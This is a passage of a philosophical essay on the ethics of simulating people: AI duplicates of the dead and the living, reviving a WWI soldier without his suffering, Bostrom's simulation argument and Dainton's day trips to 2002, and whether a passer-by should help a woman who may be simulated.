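Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics of ‘digital duplicates’ or AI simulations of real people*, propose a framework that they hope can lead to an international consensus. An earlier version, *Beyond Deepfakes* (2025), came out of a meeting of experts in Singapore. The framework is based on harm and proportionality, supported by four values: permission to use the person's information, transparency, authenticity and appropriate access. Their weight depends on the copy's purpose, such as medicine or entertainment. Co-author Sebastian Porsdam Mann says in ScienceNews' *Digital doppelgängers may extend lifespan*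 that people should always get someone's consent before making a language model of them, but that the law doesn't stop people from doing so without it.

Consent may also need renewing. *Non-death loss and GenAI* discusses chatbots that imitate a living person as he was before an illness. It recommends reassessing any consent periodically, and restricting use of the chatbot if he never agreed and nobody can validly agree for him.

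Young (2026), in *“Hollow Pursuits” and the Right Not to Be Simulated*, defends a stronger position with an example from *Star Trek*. An engineer asks his ship's computer to build an interactive version of Leah Brahms, an expert he has never met, from her technical records. He becomes attached to it, and the real Brahms is furious when she finds out. Young argues that being allowed to know things about a person doesn't entitle anyone to build an interactive copy of her. He thinks she still has a claim against being copied, though perhaps a weak one, even if someone uses the copy once in private and deletes it, and she never finds out. By this standard, Helen's permission to read Albert's letters doesn't give her the right to build a simulation of him from them.

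Young treats the dead as a separate case because they can no longer make decisions. He says their earlier wishes, their surviving relatives and the responsibilities of whoever makes the copy raise further questions. *Where extended reality and AI may take us* describes a public event where a virtual Alan Turing took part in a panel discussion. An audience member objected that the organizers might have had no right to resurrect him. The organizers hadn't thought to ask anyone's permission. They also wondered whether they had sanitized his story by giving him an ordinary seat on a panel, when the British state had treated him as a criminal for being gay.

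That worry is a reason to include what the dead suffered. It must be stronger for the digital copies of Holocaust witnesses discussed in *Digital Dybbuks and virtual Golems* (Kozlovski and Makhortykh, 2025). An avatar can describe a camp or a prosecution without feeling anything, but a conscious Albert would have to feel the gas, so respecting the dead man by being accurate could hurt the new one. Current consent rules protect only the man who is copied.

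### If he is only somebody like Albert

The advocates assume that the man who wakes in heaven is Albert. By Turchin's test, a copy is the same person if he couldn't tell from his own experience whether he was the copy or the original, and Albert couldn't. One commenter on Cannell's essay doubts that this is enough, because a mind with the same pattern might have a different history. The reply is that simulators who retrace the earth's history don't arrive at the pattern by coincidence. On Dainton's view, however, a person survives only as long as his capacities for experience do, and Albert's ended in 1917. *Digital Doppelgängers and Lifespan Extension* concedes that, on the dominant philosophical accounts, digital copies may not literally extend a person's existence, though they might preserve some of what people value about living longer.

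The missing information makes things worse, because many different men could have written Albert's thirty-one letters. Turchin would fill such gaps at random. In his example, Bob wants to revive a friend but can't remember whether the friend's surname was Smith or Simpson, so he lets a quantum event decide. If every outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality, Smith comes back in one branch and Simpson in another. Turchin hopes people in all the branches will cooperate in this way, so that everyone who ever lived comes back somewhere. If he is wrong about the branches, Helen probably gets a man who never existed. If he is right, the real Albert may return, but so will many men who resemble him, and each of them will have gone through a gas attack.

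Nobody could find out by asking. As another commenter observes, copies remember whatever their makers gave them to remember, which proves nothing.

If the new man isn't Albert, Albert, the private who died in 1917, is still dead and has gained nothing. The simulators have created someone else, without asking him, and gassed him to make him more like Albert. The new man's position is close to Margery's, except that he is also mistaken about who he is, and the simulators may share his mistake.

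The simulators would then have trouble explaining why they didn't create someone happy instead. Turchin's answer is that we don't abandon sick people because it would be cheaper to produce healthy babies. That is a good answer if Albert is a patient the simulators can save. If he isn't, they were choosing between two new people and picked the one with the worse life. Cannell says he would rather live in an afterlife with his grandparents than with anyone's better designs. That wish is natural, but it is about what he would enjoy. He adds that what he knows of his grandfather would fill about a page. His grandfather might have wanted a closer match, but Cannell says he would be content with a being who passed his "personal grandfather turing test".

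The simulators owe the new man a life of his own, whether or not he is Albert. Helen should leave him alone if he decides he isn't Albert and doesn't want to be treated as anyone's ancestor.

### Whether heaven makes up for the gas

Like Dainton, Cannell answers the objection from suffering by saying that most people would rather exist than not. He adds that a re-created person could have an afterlife of tremendous joy, and that a finite amount of pain may be small in comparison. He speculates that the earlier pain might even increase the joy by contrast.

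The afterlife could compensate people for the pain or justify causing it. If a factory's machine cuts off a worker's hand because the owner wouldn't pay for a guard, he has wronged her and owes her compensation, which a court may order him to pay. If a surgeon amputates her hand because it is gangrenous and she would otherwise die, he has a justification, so he hasn't wronged her and owes her nothing for the hand. Even a very generous payment wouldn't justify the factory owner's leaving off the guard, and neither would announcing the payment in advance. In 2009 the philosopher Stephen Maitzen accused people who defend God by pointing to heaven of confusing compensation with justification.

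Cannell's argument about finite pain shows at most that Albert will come out ahead. Endless joy would also outweigh the pain if the simulators gassed him twice, or kept him in the hospital for a year because they had forgotten to check on him, but nobody would think that made it all right. The simulators need to show that the pain was necessary for something Albert had a strong claim to, and that they couldn't have achieved it with less pain.

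These simulators can justify the suffering more easily than the historians who simulated the plague, because they are acting for Albert's sake. If the man in heaven really is Albert, bringing him back is more like pulling him out of a burning car than like dropping gold on him, since death took away most of the life he could have had. Shiffrin allows a rescuer to break an unconscious man's arm, so perhaps a rescuer could also put Albert through a painful week. But this holds only if he is the same man and there is no gentler way to save him. If either condition fails, the afterlife is compensation for a wrong, and the simulators also owe him an apology.

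### Ways to spare him

To bring Albert back with as little pain as possible, Turchin suggests a pain threshold like the one considered for Margery. The AI would calculate what the missing pain would have done to Albert's mind. For part of his last nine days, an unconscious stand-in would lie in Albert's bed, and Albert would come back afterwards as if he had been there.

Turchin would set the threshold rather high, at pain most people never feel, such as that of burning to death, so that the gaps wouldn't affect most people's identity. That might cover Albert's fifth day, when he is fighting for every breath. It probably wouldn't cover the morning he finds he can't see, or his two winters in the trenches. A lower threshold would spare him more pain, but the simulators would have to invent more of him.

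They also have to work out how the fifth day would have changed Albert without anyone living through it. If they copy his brain's processes closely enough to get this exactly right, then on the view that people run on computers are conscious, the copy is probably in pain. A cruder method would spare him the pain, but they would have to guess the result. Turchin sees part of this difficulty, pointing out that if the AI could predict a person's future states of mind without running the simulation, it wouldn't need to simulate history at all. He gives the example of a man who decides, after a night of toothache, whether to pay for an implant. The AI could skip the night and pick the decision at random, which would spare the man the pain, but he might then decide differently than he would have after the toothache.

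The stand-in also deceives other people, such as the nurse who sits up with Albert on the fifth night and thinks she is comforting someone. If the simulators also replaced her and everyone else Albert ever met, there would be far fewer victims. Bostrom calls such replacements "shadow-people", simulated only well enough that the fully simulated people don't notice anything suspicious. But then no one would have written Ada's letters to the trenches, and Albert would arrive in heaven and ask for a wife who had never existed in his world.

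Bostrom also suggests that simulators could skip parts of a person's life and give him false memories of the experiences he would typically have had. He mentions this as a far-fetched solution to the problem of evil, on which nobody has ever really suffered and all memories of suffering are illusions. In Albert's case, the simulators could stop his experience when the shells land and restart it in heaven, with memories of nine days in hospital. Nobody would have felt the gas, but Albert would believe he had, and the memory might wake him at night. The simulators could make it less distressing only by making it less like what happened. And because there is no record of what the hospital was like for him, they would have to give him a typical gassed soldier's memories. He might be proud of how bravely he had endured the gassing, and someone would eventually have to tell him that he hadn't experienced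 it.

The simplest method is to take him out before he dies. Doing this in the last minute would spare him very little, but the simulators could take him when the shells landed, before he had breathed any gas, and leave an unconscious body to go to the hospital. The usual excuse for the pain is that it shaped the person being re-created. Two winters in the trenches did shape the man who wrote the letters, but the excuse hardly applies to the gas, which shaped him only for the nine days he had left to live.

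Rescuing Albert would make the simulation slightly less accurate, because he would never dictate his last letter, which is the one Helen knows by heart. Ada, if she is conscious, would still receive the army's notice, bury her husband and live as a widow for forty years while he was safe somewhere else. The simulators could rescue her early as well, but then someone who isn't conscious would have to bring up her child.

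They could also take Albert out sooner. If they can spare him the gas, they may also have reason to spare him the Somme. Each earlier date would save him some pain but make him less like the man who wrote the letters, and the stand-in would have to deceive more people. If they took him out in 1914, the stand-in would have to come home on leave and father Helen's ancestor.

If the simulators re-create Albert at all, they have little excuse for not taking him out at least before the gas. They could then tell him the truth as soon as he was ready, without giving him any false memories. Helen could show him the thirty-first letter and explain that the first Albert dictated it when he was dying.

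## If we may be simulated ourselves

Until his hosts told him the truth, Albert thought he was living in the original world, as most of us think we are. If we are mistaken too, our simulators have done to us some of what the historians did to Margery.

Claire, a hypothetical bank worker in Leeds, slips on the steps outside the bank on an icy morning in January 2002 and breaks her leg. She believes she is an ordinary woman who has had an accident, and she may be, but she may also be a simulated person who doesn't know it.

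### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom's simulation argument depends on the fraction of all people with human-type experiences who live in simulations. He calls it $f_{sim}$ and Bostrom works it out from four quantities:

- $f_P$ is the fraction of human-level civilizations that survive until their technology is mature enough to run ancestor simulations.
- $f_I$ is the fraction of those mature civilizations that are interested in running them and have the resources.
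- $N_I$ is the average number of ancestor simulations that each interested civilization runs.
- $H$ is the average number of people who live in a civilization before it matures.

Multiplying the first three gives the average number of simulated histories for each original one. Each history contains about $H$ people, so:

$$f_{sim} = \frac{f_P f_I N_I H}{f_P f_I N_I H + H} = \frac{f_P f_I N_I}{f_P f_I N_I + 1}$$

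The top line counts simulated people, and the bottom line adds the originals. $H$ cancels out.

Suppose a tenth of civilizations mature, one in a thousand of those runs ancestor simulations, and each of these runs a million. Then there are 0.1 × 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 100 simulated histories for every original one, so 100/101 of all histories, or about 99 percent, are simulated.

In this example, 999 out of every 1,000 mature civilizations already abstain, perhaps for moral reasons, and almost everybody is simulated anyway. If the other numbers stay the same, the fraction falls only when abstention is close to universal:

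| Mature civilizations that run ancestor simulations | Fraction of people who are simulated |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1% |

Bostrom doubted that a moral ban on such simulations would spread across civilizations, and a ban looks unlikely even within one. Saad estimates that if large simulations with conscious minds become feasible, there is about a 5 percent chance that humans will universally enforce a ban on them. He puts the chance that we lose control to artificial agents who choose not to run them at about 15 percent.

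*A Patch for the Simulation Argument* (Bostrom and Kulczycki, 2011) identified and repaired a mistake in the formula, which treats all civilizations as though they had similar populations. For example, there might have been only two civilizations, one that died out after a trillion people had lived in it, and one in which a billion people lived before it matured and simulated its past ten times. The formula would put the simulated fraction at 83 percent, but only 10 billion of about 1,011 billion people, or 1 percent, would have been simulated.

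One fix is to assume that such differences in population are not astronomically large, and the other is to compare only people at our own point in history. For the second, Bostrom and Kulczycki suggest ranking people by how close their birth was to the making of the first one-megahertz processor. At most one person in each history has a rank of exactly one billion, however large the population, so anyone with that rank can ask how many of the people who share it are simulated.

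### From the fraction to ourselves

The more controversial step is from "99 percent of people are simulated" to "I am 99 percent likely to be simulated". Bostrom defends it with an analogy. If 99 percent of people carry a stretch of DNA with no noticeable effects, and you haven't been tested for it, you should be 99 percent confident that you carry it. He adds that if 99 percent of people were simulated and everyone bet on being simulated, nearly everyone would win.

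This reasoning works only if you have no information about which group you belong to. The philosopher Brian Weatherson argued in 2003 that Bostrom's principle doesn't support his conclusion, and some critics think that ordinary people do have such information. If Claire is an original, she sees real ice, whereas a simulated Claire only seems to see it, or sees something made of bits. The two women couldn't tell their experiences apart, but on some theories of knowledge the original still has better evidence. Most people drawn to Bostrom's argument see this as a technicality, because the simulated Claire would claim the same advantage.

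Another problem is that nobody has counted the simulations. Geneticists can test a sample of the population, but we estimate the number of simulations from what computers can do in our world. If our world is simulated, the computer running it may obey different physics, as Bostrom allows, and our estimates may be a poor guide to it. This makes a figure like 99 percent look much too precise, though it is a weak reason for confidence that we are originals, since the objection rests on the assumption that we are simulated. Bostrom recommends dividing one's confidence roughly evenly among his three possibilities, which leaves about a one-in-three chance that we are simulated.

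### A day trip to 2002

Dainton can reach a similar conclusion without relying on conscious computers. He counts days instead of lives, because few people would want to spend a whole life in a brain-fed simulation. The six billion people who lived through 2002 had just over two trillion days of experience that year.

Dainton then supposes that immersive trips to the past become common, and that everyone from then on spends one day of their life in a simulated 2002. If humanity lasts another ten thousand generations with an average population of ten billion, people will make a hundred trillion such trips, or about fifty simulated days for every day a person lived in the original 2002. With a million generations of a hundred billion people each, there would be fifty thousand simulated days for each original one.

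On the larger figures, the ratio is still fifty to one even if few people care about 2002 in a few thousand years and only one in a thousand ever goes. Dainton also suggests that the period might be popular because people want to know what it was like when humans first realized that they could be simulated.

Claire, then, could be any of three people:

- She could be an original, and her fall an accident that nobody arranged.
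- She could be an inhabitant, in which case nobody asked her whether she wanted to live in this world.
- She could be a visitor who agreed to spend a day in 2002 and has forgotten agreeing.

Claire can't tell from the ice or her leg whether she is an original, an inhabitant or a visitor. If we combine the two examples, there would be a hundred inhabitants and fifty visitors for every original. This estimate is crude because Dainton assumes that our civilization survives, while Bostrom's average includes civilizations that don't. If computers can't be conscious, Claire can't be one of the computer-run inhabitants, so if she is simulated, she is more likely to be a visitor.

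Some people might prefer to be visitors, since they could look forward to waking up in a more advanced century. Dainton warns that their 21st-century personalities may turn out to be as artificial as their surroundings. Their real lives may also disappoint them, since people satisfied with their circumstances have less reason to take such trips.

Even if Claire is a visitor, she may not have agreed to break her leg. She may have been a child on a school trip, or an adult who consented only to a quiet day at a bank and has forgotten doing so.

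### We don't object, so why should they?

The possibility that we are simulated seems to give our descendants an excuse. Dainton's defence of ancestor simulations relies on their people being about as glad to exist as we are. A future simulator could turn this into an argument:

1. We may well be simulated, and we don't object.
2. The people we simulate would feel as we do.
3. So they wouldn't object either, and we may simulate them.

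Step 1 treats our silence as agreement. When a chairman asks for objections and nobody speaks, he can fairly record that the members agreed, because they heard the motion and could have opposed it. He couldn't do so if he had never told them about the meeting. Most people have never heard of the simulation argument, so their failure to complain about their simulators isn't agreement either.

People who have read Bostrom know that they might be simulated, and some of them sincerely don't mind. But they don't know what their simulators are doing, such as whether the simulators are withholding a cure for a disease that will kill a loved one. They have no one to complain to and no way to leave. If we are simulated, our simulators could also have made us more placid, or chosen to run only worlds whose people rarely complain.

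Even if we could get around all this and establish that we accept our situation, what this proves would depend on which situation we are in. If we are originals, nobody has simulated us, so we have not accepted being simulated. If we are visitors, we may have agreed beforehand, but inhabitants could not have, because they did not exist before the simulation. If we are inhabitants, those of us who don't mind can speak only for themselves.

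Our attitude to our own lives is still useful evidence about whether a simulated life can be worth living. Suppose Claire learns that she has always been simulated. She might be upset, but she probably wouldn't conclude that her friendships and good days had been worthless. If most of us would react the same way, it is hard to argue that being simulated makes a life bad.

The same exercise also shows what we would resent. If Claire's nephew had died of leukaemia and she learned that someone could have cured him by changing a line of code, she would be furious. We can predict that the people we simulate would be just as furious with us if we could cure them that easily and didn't. Anyone who infers from their similarity to us that they would be glad to exist has to accept this prediction too.

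### Banning simulations for one's own sake

Dainton considers whether people might give up simulations out of self-interest. Future generations will know the simulation argument, and they may realize that none of them can rule out being simulated unless they restrict lifelike simulations. If they dislike that uncertainty enough, they might outlaw such simulations even if they don't care at all about the inhabitants.

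He isn't confident that they will, for three reasons. Lifelike simulations will probably be popular and profitable entertainment, so the public and powerful companies would oppose a ban. Most people also won't take the argument seriously until they have been on a fully immersive trip themselves, and by then it will be too late, because there will have been billions of trips. Finally, a ban would have to last indefinitely, and nobody could be sure that a later generation wouldn't lift it.

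Dainton observes that people who find it unbearable not to know whether they are simulated could escape the worry for a while by entering a simulation of a time when nobody had it. If many people did this, most of those who seemed to be living in that time would be visitors in a simulation, which might make the uncertainty worse.

A deeper problem is that the self-interested ban may not be able to do what its supporters want. Claire is already either an original or simulated, so voting against simulations in 2002 can't change how her own life began.

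Many Puritans in Margery's London believed that God had chosen whom to save before anyone was born, and that nothing they did could change his choice. They also believed that a godly life was a sign of having been chosen. A Puritan who gave up drinking might feel more hopeful, but by his own beliefs he had only gained evidence that he was chosen and had not affected whether he was.

Bostrom says that if we ever run our own ancestor simulations, we will have strong evidence that civilizations survive and simulate their past, and we will have to conclude that we are simulated ourselves. Voting to ban these simulations and then abstaining would be evidence against this, but usually much weaker. In the worked example, 999 in 1,000 mature civilizations abstain and almost everyone is still simulated, so we should have expected one more abstention anyway.

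A permanent ban would be better evidence in one special case. Suppose we are in an accurate simulation made by descendants of the people it copies. Those people did what we do, so if we gave up simulations for ever, they did too, and their descendants could not have made us. But we could never confirm that the ban was permanent, and it wouldn't rule out other simulators. Dainton points out that aliens could learn enough about us from our radio and television broadcasts to simulate human lives, even if we had died out long before the signals reached them.

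Decision theorists have argued for decades about whether it can be rational to do something because of what it would be evidence for, even if it can't bring that thing about. Anyone who thinks so has a small selfish reason to support a ban. Everyone else should support it only for its effects. If we are originals, a ban could prevent people like Margery from suffering through a simulated plague. That would be an excellent reason to support it, but the ban wouldn't make any of us less likely to be simulated.

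### What our suffering would say about our simulators

Religious believers have a particular reason to be interested in simulators. If God is all-powerful and perfectly good, it is hard to see why he allows natural evils, which are suffering caused by things like earthquakes and diseases rather than by human choices. Dainton cites an estimate that cancer kills about 80,000 children a year. He also notes that elephants rarely get cancer, partly because they have twenty copies of a tumour-suppressing gene, while humans have one. He asks whether God couldn't have given us the same protection.

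Dainton answers that God may not have designed our world. Perhaps God made an original world with far less natural evil, and free, fallible people there made ours. The simulators would then be to blame for childhood cancer, as a video game's designers are to blame for its violence. Some Christian thinkers have blamed Satan in much the same way. Dainton thinks science has left little room for demons who cause earthquakes, but simulators would need no supernatural powers.

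This gives believers a reason to think they are simulated even if they expect simulations to be rare. Someone who is certain that a good God exists, and who can't explain natural evil in any other way, should be almost certain that she lives in a simulation. Johnson (2011), in *Natural Evil and the Simulation Hypothesis*, accepts the inference but argues that it is bad news for believers, because it commits them to the "very unpalatable position" that God didn't design our universe, which is most likely a computer simulation. Dainton agrees that many won't like this at first, but thinks they might come to accept it if the alternatives are worse.

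One might object that a good God would never have allowed anyone to invent such technology. Dainton replies that the laws of nature already allow weapons that cause terrible suffering, and that most simulated people may have good lives. On this view, the simulators are like other wrongdoers whom God doesn't stop, so blaming them for cancer won't satisfy a believer who can't understand why God allows murder.

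The solution also fits poorly with historical simulation. If our world is a faithful copy, the original had the same cancers, and believers still have to explain those. The solution works only if the simulators added diseases that the original lacked, and Dainton accepts that the original world would differ from ours in this way. But then our simulators have even less excuse than Margery's, who could at least say that they found the plague in the records.

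People who don't start from a belief in God may draw the opposite conclusion. Christophe Facal, a philosopher at McGill University, argues that the problem of evil makes it less likely that we are simulated. Because humans have extended moral concern to more and more others, he infers that advanced simulators would most probably regard simulated beings as moral subjects, and so would be reluctant to make a world like ours.

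If you start with even odds that we are simulated, and think that an original world would certainly contain as much suffering as ours but only one simulated world in four would, then the suffering lowers the chance that we are simulated to one in five. If you think simulators would be as indifferent as nature, the suffering doesn't change the odds. Dainton's believer gets a different answer because she is sure that the original world had a good creator, so she expects to find the suffering outside that world.

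We therefore can't conclude from our suffering that we have simulators, but if we do, they either want us to suffer, accept it for the sake of something else, or don't know about it. The last is a real possibility. Saad estimates that if large simulations with conscious minds become feasible, there is about a 40 percent chance that we will run them on a large scale without believing that they contain conscious minds. Such simulators wouldn't be cruel, but they might be reckless, like a man who shoots at a shed for practice without checking whether anyone is inside.

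Whether Claire has a complaint against any simulators depends on who she is. If she is an original, her world is not a simulation, so she has no simulators to complain about. If she is an inhabitant, she has much the same complaints as Margery, and if a person can be wronged without discovering it, she has them now. If she is a visitor who validly agreed to a day that might include a broken leg, she can complain only if the operators have gone beyond what she agreed to.

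Bostrom points out that simulators can't be sure they aren't simulated themselves, and that whoever simulates them might reward or punish them for how they behave. He suggests that this could give everyone, at every level, a selfish reason to act morally. A historian simulating the plague might consider this, but it would be a mistake to rely on it, because her own simulators may have no interest in morality or may be studying history as she is.

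### Should we live differently?

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *How To Live In A Simulation* (2001) that even a small chance of being simulated should affect how we live. He thinks we should make decisions by averaging over the worlds we might be in, giving more weight to the likelier ones. If some of those worlds are simulations where our actions would have different effects, that possibility should have some influence on our decisions.

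He guesses that most historical simulations will be for entertainment, and imagines one of a party on the eve of the millennium, which someone from the future attends as a guest. To save computing power, it includes only the party and what the guests can see from the building, and it lasts one night. A simulated person at the party who hoped to live as long as possible would want the visitor to enjoy himself and stay. They would have no reason to save for retirement, because the simulation will end before then, or to help the poor in Ethiopia, because the simulation doesn't include them.

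None of us knows that we are at such a party, but Hanson thinks that many possible simulations would give us reason to act in similar ways. Because they are likely to end early, and some of the people in them may be crude imitations without minds, he concludes that, all else being equal, you should live more for today and care less about others. He also recommends being entertaining, taking part in important events, and keeping famous people interested in you, since a visitor from the future may well have chosen to be someone famous.

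When Hanson discussed the essay on a mailing list in March 2001, the programmer Hal Finney called it interesting but a bit "iffy", since he had counted 21 "if"s in it. He objected that such speculation depends heavily on what the simulators want. If they are studying ordinary life, for example, an entertaining person could spoil their results. Dainton doubts that anyone could follow all of Hanson's advice at once, and suspects that someone who tried might become obnoxious enough to be deleted sooner.

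The advice to care less about others is the most troubling part, but the argument for it is weaker than it looks, even if Hanson's method of averaging is right. An ancestor simulation contains about 100 billion conscious people, while a simulation of one person's life contains one. Bostrom therefore calculates that there would have to be about 100 billion times as many of these solitary simulations as ancestor simulations before most simulated people were in them. Even if you think there is a 5 percent chance that everyone in Ethiopia is unconscious or doesn't exist, averaging over the possibilities leaves you with 95 percent of your former reason to help them. And if the world may end soon, you have reason to put less money into your pension, which leaves more to spend on people who are hungry today.

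Jenkins thinks it highly probable that we are in a historical simulation. He expects the simulators to end it at about the time people inside it could create their own simulations, to avoid simulations within simulations. He estimates that this will be around 2050, and concludes that long-range planning beyond that date would be futile.

Bostrom also thinks that simulators might stop a simulation at about that stage, because a civilization with its own simulations would take a lot of computing power to run. But Jenkins's conclusion doesn't follow even if the world will probably stop. A city that builds a sea wall to last until 2100 wastes some money if the world stops in 2050, but people may drown if the world continues and there is no wall. Even someone who thought there was a 90 percent chance that the world would stop could sensibly vote for the wall, just as people insure their houses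 against fires that will probably never happen.

Bostrom and Dainton both think we should carry on much as before. New Scientist (2002) quotes Bostrom as saying that anyone who changed their life because they might be simulated "would be a mad loony". In his published work, he argues that we know so little about our simulators' plans that studying our world in the usual way is still the best guide to how it works. Even if our ice is simulated, we can still learn by ordinary study that it is slippery and that salt melts it.

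Dainton adds that knowing the probability of being simulated would be of little use unless we also knew what kind of simulation it was and what the simulators wanted. He still expects the idea to affect some people. It could comfort someone who regrets what she has done, because the consequences might not have been real. Political leaders may come to think their own lives are especially likely to be simulated, since simulators would probably be most interested in unusual lives. That could be dangerous if a president concluded that the people he was about to bomb were part of a game.

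### Whether to help Claire

Tom is walking past the bank when Claire falls. He has read Dainton, and he reasons that there are about fifty visitors for every original. He thinks she probably chose this visit and that people who choose such things should be left to experience them, so he keeps walking.

Suppose he is right about the fifty, and there are no inhabitants. Suppose also, generously, that every visitor validly agreed to break a leg and would rather Tom didn't interfere. Then one of the 51 women lying on the ice has never agreed to anything. If an hour there without help is a thousand times as bad for her as calling an ambulance is for Tom, then on average his call prevents about 20 times (1,000 ÷ 51) as much harm as it causes him.

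Dainton's larger figure of fifty thousand visitors for every original would reverse this result only if Tom could be practically certain of it. If he admits even a 1 percent chance that there are no simulations, there is at least a 1 percent chance that Claire has never agreed to anything, and the expected benefit of the call is still about ten times the burden on him.

His other assumptions are even less realistic. If a tenth of the fifty visitors signed up only for a quiet day at a bank, six of the 51 women haven't agreed to the broken leg. If there are also a hundred inhabitants for every original, at least 101 of every 151 women haven't agreed to it.

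Tom should call the ambulance even if he knew that Claire had agreed to all of it. Mountaineers choose to risk a broken leg, but rescuers still go out when one of them breaks a leg. The climber's choice means she can't blame anyone else for the fall, but she is still in pain and wants help. If Claire wanted to know what it was like to live in Leeds in 2002, that would include finding out how a stranger would respond to seeing her slip on the ice.
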